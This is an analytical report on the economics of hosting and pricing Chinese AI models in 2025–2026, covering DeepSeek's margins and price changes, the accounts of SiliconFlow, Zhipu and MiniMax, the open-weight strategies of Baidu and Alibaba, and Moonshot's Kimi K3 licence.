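Other companies could soon run DeepSeek's models almost as fast as DeepSeek did. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), published in May, describes an open-source system on 96 Nvidia H100 chips that nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput. For inputs of 2,000 tokens, each server generating output produced 22,300 tokens a second. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of the official price for DeepSeek's chat model. That figure covers only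 the rent of the output servers, at $2 per chip per hour and running at full speed. At a tenth of that load, the cost would be $2 per million tokens, close to the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1. Luchen had left the market two months before the paper was published, and DeepSeek had released much of its own serving software only in the last week of February.

Both sides could therefore be right. DeepSeek could serve R1 at a high margin if its users paid, and a new host with slower software and unpredictable traffic could lose money at the same price.

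### What SiliconFlow's accounts show

SiliconFlow sells access to open models made by others. Its accounts, which it had to publish when it applied to list in Hong Kong in June 2026, are better evidence on hosting than either calculation. According to Cheng's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute*, its revenue rose from 7.3 million yuan in 2024 to 55.3 million in 2025, while its gross margin fell from 39.4% to −24%. It spent 59.6 million yuan on computing power, more than its revenue. It made most of its purchases from five providers of computing power and cloud services, so the money from hosting open models went largely to the owners of the machines.

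The loss came from SiliconFlow's public cloud business, which runs open models for customers. China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth* reported that this business had a gross margin of −119%, which means a gross loss of about 35 million yuan on revenue of 29.3 million. The rest of the company must then have made a gross profit of about 21.5 million yuan on revenue of 26.1 million, a margin of roughly 82%. That part of the business installs SiliconFlow's software in customers' own data centres, so that they can run open models on their own hardware.

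Wallstreetcn's report on the filing attributes the negative margin to low utilisation, because SiliconFlow had rented computing power ahead of demand and was not yet using all of it. That supports You Yang's point about spare capacity, and margins could improve as traffic grows. Price competition also played a part. SiliconFlow's prospectus acknowledges that hosts often have to supply small customers close to or below cost. The company gave away vouchers worth 54.2 million yuan in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue, and booked them as marketing, according to 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026). Its gross margin would have been even worse if it had counted them as a cost of service.

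### Baidu changes its mind

Baidu had been the most prominent Chinese defender of closed models. In remarks to staff in April 2024, Robin Li argued that closed models had a real business model, and that only a company that made money could get the computing power and researchers it needed to stay ahead. He also thought closed models were cheaper to run than open ones of equal ability. That month he told a developers' conference that open models would fall further and further behind.

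DeepSeek's releases made the last prediction hard to defend. On 13 February 2025 Baidu announced that its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, would become free on 1 April, ending the paid subscription for its best version. The next day it said it would publish the weights of its upcoming ERNIE 4.5 models from 30 June. It launched ERNIE 4.5 in March and made the chatbot free two weeks early. On 30 June it released the weights of ten versions, the largest with 424 billion parameters.

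Baidu said it was making its chatbot free because of better technology and falling costs. Li gave investors a different reason for open weights on 18 February, saying Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that publishing the best models could greatly increase their use, because people try an open model out of curiosity.

The timing suggests that Baidu was also defending itself, although it did not say so. Its first announcement came less than four weeks after R1's release, when Baidu was already selling access to DeepSeek's models on its cloud. TMTPost described an industry waiting to see whether Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance would keep developing their own models or use DeepSeek's. A company that charged for a closed model had to persuade customers that it was better than an open one available from many providers.

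Baidu's cloud revenue rose by 42% in the first quarter of 2025, to 6.7 billion yuan, before Baidu had published any ERNIE 4.5 weights. The increase therefore doesn't show whether releasing the weights made money.

### Alibaba's case for open models

Alibaba had the clearest reason to give its Qwen models away, since it rented out servers that could run them. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that large models would become the next operating system and that Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba has less control over Qwen's users than Google has over Android's, because a company can run Qwen on a rival's cloud without using any Alibaba service.

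AI products helped lift Alibaba's cloud revenue growth to 36% in the December 2025 quarter, according to Eberly's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. But closed models can bring in cloud customers too. The argument specific to open weights is that they reach developers who would never have signed up for an Alibaba account. Downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had passed one billion by January 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud, but a download brings in money only if the user later buys something.

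The table shows Alibaba's cloud revenue in the June and September quarters of each year, in billions of yuan. Alibaba gave amounts for AI-related revenue in 2026. For earlier quarters, the table shows upper limits calculated from Alibaba's statements that this revenue at least doubled every year.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | AI-related revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 26.5 | 6% | at most 3.1 |
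| September 2024 | 29.6 | 7% | at most 4.5 |
| June 2025 | 33.4 | 26% | at most 6.2 |
| September 2025 | 39.8 | 34% | at most 9.0 |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 12.4 |
| September 2026 | 61.0 | 53% | 17.9 |

The latest quarter's figures come from Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026), and its AI-related revenue comes from 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026). Alibaba added its chip business to the cloud segment in the June 2026 quarter, but this barely affects the comparison because it raised the June 2025 figure by only about 20 million yuan.

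Cloud revenue more than doubled in two years, and AI-related products accounted for at least 42% of the increase in the second year. Much of the recent growth came from outside customers. Revenue from them rose by 29% in the September 2025 quarter, according to the earnings call published by MarketBeat (2025), while the cloud unit's total revenue grew faster. A year later, revenue from outside customers rose by 64%, outpacing the unit's total.

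These figures fit Alibaba's argument, but they cannot show how much open weights contributed. Alibaba was already publishing Qwen weights in 2024, when its cloud grew by only 6% or 7%. Demand for AI then rose across the industry, and Alibaba spent heavily on new servers to meet it. Its customers include AI labs that rent chips to train and run their own models, and would need them whether or not Qwen was open. Alibaba also sold access to closed models. It did not release the weights of its strongest Max models through 2025, and released the Qwen3.8-Max weights only in August 2026, after most of the growth in the table.

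The cloud's profits also exclude much of the cost of making the models, so its 12% margin doesn't measure the return on Qwen. In the June 2026 quarter, the cloud segment earned 5.6 billion yuan in adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out some costs, such as share-based pay. Alibaba (2026) reported its model labs and AI applications as a separate segment, which lost 13.9 billion yuan. Together, the two segments lost more than 8 billion. Some of that loss came from running and promoting Qwen's consumer app, so it overstates the cost of developing open models.

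### ByteDance's growth with closed models

ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed. The research firm IDC estimated that ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, handled 49.2% of the tokens that models processed on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025, against 27% for Alibaba. Over the full year, Volcano Engine, Alibaba and Baidu were the three largest suppliers of tokens, and SiliconFlow was fourth with 1.5%, according to DoNews's *拆解硅基流动，独立“卖铲人”的生存之道* (2026).

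ByteDance didn't need to publish its best models to find users, because it already had popular apps, low prices and the means to buy large numbers of chips. It also sold access to DeepSeek's open models, so it could profit from open weights without giving away Doubao's.

Alibaba had the largest share of China's AI cloud market in 2025, at 38.1%, according to the research firm Omdia. A company can lead that market without processing the most tokens, because customers also rent chips and buy storage, and a token from a small model brings in much less than one from a large model. Open weights may have helped Alibaba win some of those customers. But Alibaba and ByteDance differed in too many other ways to tell from their results whether Alibaba would have earned less with a closed Qwen.

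## Margins, price rises and licence limits in 2026

After two years of cuts, the average price of Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Some vendors were still cutting prices. In May the phone and car maker Xiaomi lowered prices for its MiMo models by up to 99%.

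CAICT's figure is a "normalised" average. According to 科学网 (2026), the institute converted the vendors' different ways of charging to a common basis, presumably yuan per million tokens. The 2026 figure covers January to August. The average can rise even if no existing model's price does, because vendors keep replacing old models with better, more expensive ones. Customers also got faster service, with Chinese models generating an average of 78 tokens a second in August, against 38 in 2025. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged 117.8 yuan, almost nine times the Chinese figure.

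The average is also a poor guide to what customers pay. Wang Yuntao (2026), a deputy chief engineer at CAICT's AI institute, points out that a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so the bill grows faster than the conversation. He cites a media test in which some platforms used up to ten times as many tokens as others running the same model to solve the same school arithmetic puzzle.

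### Which prices rose and which fell

Prices rose most for the strongest models. According to 证券日报's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* (2026), Moonshot charged 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than three times the price of its predecessor, while prices for small models and basic open models did not rise nearly as much. Zhipu raised prices three times during the year. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called this a return to normal commercial value and said prolonged low-price competition was bad for the industry. In 2024 he had welcomed the idea of models becoming as cheap as water and electricity.

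证券日报 attributes the increases partly to a change in customers. In 2024 many users were trying models out and would leave if the price rose. By 2026 more of them were businesses running agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software. Agents can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a conversation. A business that depends on an agent every day has more reason to pay for reliability. Some cities have begun to subsidise users. Nanjing announced vouchers in October that cover part of what developers of certain AI models spend on tokens.

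In the *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026), Xiaomi MiMo attributed its price cuts to improved handling of sliding-window attention, in which parts of a model look only at the most recent tokens and need no cache for older ones. The company said it now moved about a seventh as much cached data between different kinds of memory and could cache nearly five times as many tokens. Those savings are large, but the largest cut on the list was 99%, to a hundredth of the old price, so either the old price was far above cost or Xiaomi accepted a much thinner margin.

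Other companies followed in June. Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models, Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70%, and Alibaba offered its newest closed model, Qwen3.7-Max, at half price during a shopping festival.

### DeepSeek's prices

DeepSeek both cut and raised its prices within four months. It released V4 as a preview with open weights on 24 April 2026 and cut the price of the larger version, V4-Pro, by 75% within days. It also cut the price of cached input by 90% for all its models. Zhang reported in May, in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, that the V4-Pro discount would stay.

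In June, DeepSeek told developers that it would double prices at busy times, which would have brought V4-Pro's output price to 12 yuan per million tokens, according to Yicai. When DeepSeek (2026) announced the final version of V4-Pro on 13 August, it also raised the ordinary price, so the peak output price became 27 yuan.

The table shows V4-Pro's prices in dollars per million tokens. The launch prices come from Parameter (2026) and the others from DeepSeek's pages, including *Models & Pricing*.

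| V4-Pro price | Cached input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, April | 0.145 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| After the spring cuts | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| From 17 August, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 |

Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that the peak price of output was more than four times the old price. But it was only 14% higher than in April, and input was still cheaper than at launch. Most of the August increase therefore reversed a discount that DeepSeek had called permanent.

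The price of cached input rose twelvefold at peak times, but this added little to most bills. For example, if an agent sends a million tokens, 90% of them cached, and receives 50,000 back, the bill was about 0.62 yuan before August. It is now 2.52 yuan at peak times, including 0.27 yuan for cached input, and 1.26 yuan at other times.

Peak prices apply for seven hours of the Beijing working day, with a two-hour break at midday. DeepSeek soon exempted weekends, and in September public holidays too, so peak prices now cover at most 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A customer with evenly spread use pays an average of about 16 yuan for output, up from 6. In New York the peak hours fall in the evening and at night, so American companies can do a full day's work at the lower rate.

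DeepSeek said its peak and off-peak pricing was meant to allocate its resources more reasonably. This makes sense for a company that pays for its servers around the clock, since a job moved from the afternoon to the night uses a machine that might otherwise be idle. DeepSeek also lowered some prices again in September. 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026) lists its smaller Flash model at 1 yuan for off-peak input and 4 yuan for output. The input price is the same as V2's in 2024.

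When Tencent Cloud cut its price for DeepSeek-V4 by 97.5%, it was almost certainly passing on DeepSeek's own reductions rather than undercutting the developer. DeepSeek made two cuts in the spring, of 75% and 90%, which together left cached input for V4-Pro at 2.5% of its original price (0.25 × 0.1). The 97.5% figure fits only cached input, since DeepSeek cut the prices of other input and output by 75%.

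Competition among hosts doesn't always lower an open model's price, either. Doubleword, an outside host, charges the same as DeepSeek's peak rate for new input and output on immediate requests, and the same as its off-peak rate on requests that can wait 24 hours, according to its price list, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. For cached input, it charges about three times as much as DeepSeek. This is only one host, but it appears to treat DeepSeek's price as the market price rather than trying to undercut it.

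Closed models put more pressure on DeepSeek. Around the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026). Two weeks later, DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro, making it more expensive than Luna at all hours.

### The ten-month rule

DeepSeek's low prices did not necessarily mean low margins. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that computing equipment should pay for itself in ten months. If equipment costs 100 million yuan, it then has to bring in 10 million a month. Over a working life of five years, or 60 months, it brings in 600 million:

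*Gross margin = 1 − 100/600 = 1 − 10/60 = 83.3%*

This figure is very close to the 82.9% that the research firm Sacra gave for DeepSeek's API business in the first seven months of 2026. The similarity makes both figures more plausible, but the rule is a target for buying equipment, so it cannot confirm what DeepSeek earned.

The calculation counts only the purchase of the equipment. It leaves out:

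- electricity, cooling and space in a data centre
- repairs, network connections and the cost of borrowing
- the staff who run the service
- research, training and failed experiments
- free use of DeepSeek's app and website.

It also assumes that the machines earn as much in their fifth year as in their first. If their revenue halved every year, they would bring in 232.5 million yuan over five years and the margin would be 57%. If their revenue stayed constant but DeepSeek replaced them after three years, the margin would be 72%.

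If Sacra's figure is right, DeepSeek was earning a high gross margin before the August price increase, mostly at the discounted rates. It would not have needed to raise prices to cover the cost of serving tokens. A shortage of computing power at busy times and the need to pay for research are better explanations.

Liang's remarks come from a purported transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors that circulated on the Chinese internet, and he has not confirmed it. The Lowdown, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated selected answers, but the ten-month rule is not among them. In the translated answers, he says that a very high profit margin would be abnormal and that model companies should make a "reasonable profit". That can be consistent with a gross margin of 83%, because gross margin is calculated before research and salaries are deducted.

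### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot combined open weights with a high price. It began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own platform, and published the weights on 27 July. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them would require 20 of the 80-gigabyte chips DeepSeek used in 2025, not counting memory for a cache. Few customers can run K3 themselves, so most will need a hosting provider.

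The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* restricts who can host the model. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data, for example through an API. A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue, from all sources, over any 12 months.

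Several uses remain free:

- A company of any size can run K3 internally, as long as it does not give outsiders access to the model or its output.
- A company can build K3 into a feature of its own product. If the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must display the name "Kimi K3".
- An intermediary can pass requests on to a host without running the model itself.

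The previous licence, for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was much looser and required only that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the new revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that sells models exceeds it. A few small hosts fall below it, such as SiliconFlow, whose 2025 revenue of 55.3 million yuan (about $8 million) would have let it sell K3 without an agreement.

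The licence addresses the main weakness of open weights as a business: competing hosts can push the price down to the cost of serving the model. If that cost is 0.6 yuan per million tokens and the developer charges hosts a fee of 0.2, hosts lose money at any price below 0.8, and the developer earns 0.2 yuan for every million tokens they serve. The licence does not set a fee, but Interconnected expects Moonshot to take a share of hosts' revenue.

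Moonshot still had reasons to publish the weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to Interconnected, whereas its open models found users abroad. Moonshot was also short of computing power and had to temporarily stop accepting new customers after K3's launch. Publishing the weights lets other hosts serve the customers it turns away. But an American host now needs a contract with a Chinese company, and the US government could block that contract more easily than a download.

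### What a host could earn on K3

At K3's list price, a million input tokens cost $3 and a million output tokens cost $15. On one estimate, a host would spend about $17.70 renting the computing to process both, leaving 30 cents of the $18 in revenue, a gross margin of 1.7%. A licence fee of 2% would turn that into a loss. The estimate depends on how fast the host's servers run and how busy they are, as in the 2025 dispute over R1, so a more efficient host could do considerably better.

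Caching lowers the host's cost, but the host gains only if it keeps part of the saving. Suppose the host spends $2.70 of the $17.70 on input and $15 on output, and that 90% of the input is already in the cache and costs almost nothing to process. Its cost falls to $15.27. If it charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, its revenue falls to $15.57 and it still keeps 30 cents.

The margin changes if the host bills fewer tokens at the lower cached rate than it served from the cache. If 90% of the input were cached but only 10% were billed at that rate, revenue would be $17.73 and the margin about 14%. Wang Yuntao describes this practice and points out that only the provider knows how much of a customer's input came from the cache.

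K3's price also limits how much Moonshot can charge hosts. After cutting prices in the summer, OpenAI charged $2 for input and $12 for output on GPT-5.6 Terra, its middle model, which made Terra cheaper than K3. A host that added a licence fee to K3's list price would have to persuade customers to pay even more for an open model.

### API margins and company accounts

Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had to publish their accounts. Their prospectuses give separate gross margins for API sales and for the rest of the business.

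| Company and period | API and cloud services | Other business | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | −0.4% | 59.1% (models installed on customers' own systems) | 50.0% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 69.4% | 4.7% (consumer apps) | 23.3% |

Zhipu and MiniMax had both published the weights of leading models, but Zhipu roughly broke even on API sales while MiniMax earned a high margin, so open weights alone cannot explain either result. MiniMax's platform also sold speech and video models, which faced less competition from open-weight models. Zhipu made its gross profit by installing models for customers who wanted to keep their data in-house, much as SiliconFlow did.

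Neither company came close to covering its research costs. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million yuan. MiniMax lost $512 million in nine months on revenue of $53 million, although much of the loss came from a change in the accounting value of shares held by investors. Excluding such items, it lost $186 million.

MiniMax had a company-wide gross margin of 17.8% in the first half of 2026 and made another loss. DeepSeek's 82.9% margin is not directly comparable because it covers only API sales and leaves out the cost of its free app. MiniMax's own API margin in 2025 was three times its company-wide margin.

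### Many tokens, little revenue

A high margin on a very low price still brings in little money. In September 2026 DeepSeek's models accounted for 58% of the tokens but only 6.6% of the spending on Vercel, an American company that passes developers' requests to many models. On average, customers paid about one-twentieth as much per token for DeepSeek's models as for other companies' models.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of work. Cached input costs far less than output, so a model that developers use for long, repetitive tasks will have a low average price. Vercel's customers are mainly software developers and may not be typical of the market. But the figures date from after DeepSeek's August price increase, and DeepSeek still processed most of the tokens for a small share of the money. Some of that money may have gone to other hosts of its models.

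### DeepSeek's outside investors

Liang's hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek's research, but in May 2026 the company completed its first outside funding round. According to The Lowdown, it raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), 40% of it from Liang himself. In August, Rai reported that DeepSeek was raising more money and preparing to go public, possibly before the end of the year.

API sales could not have financed investment on that scale. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang hopes for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026. With revenue of $300 million and a gross margin of 83%, DeepSeek would have about $250 million left for salaries, research and training. It would take 30 years of gross profit at that level to match what the company raised in May. Liang nevertheless told investors that DeepSeek was not far from making a net profit. He also said that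 selling API access could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.
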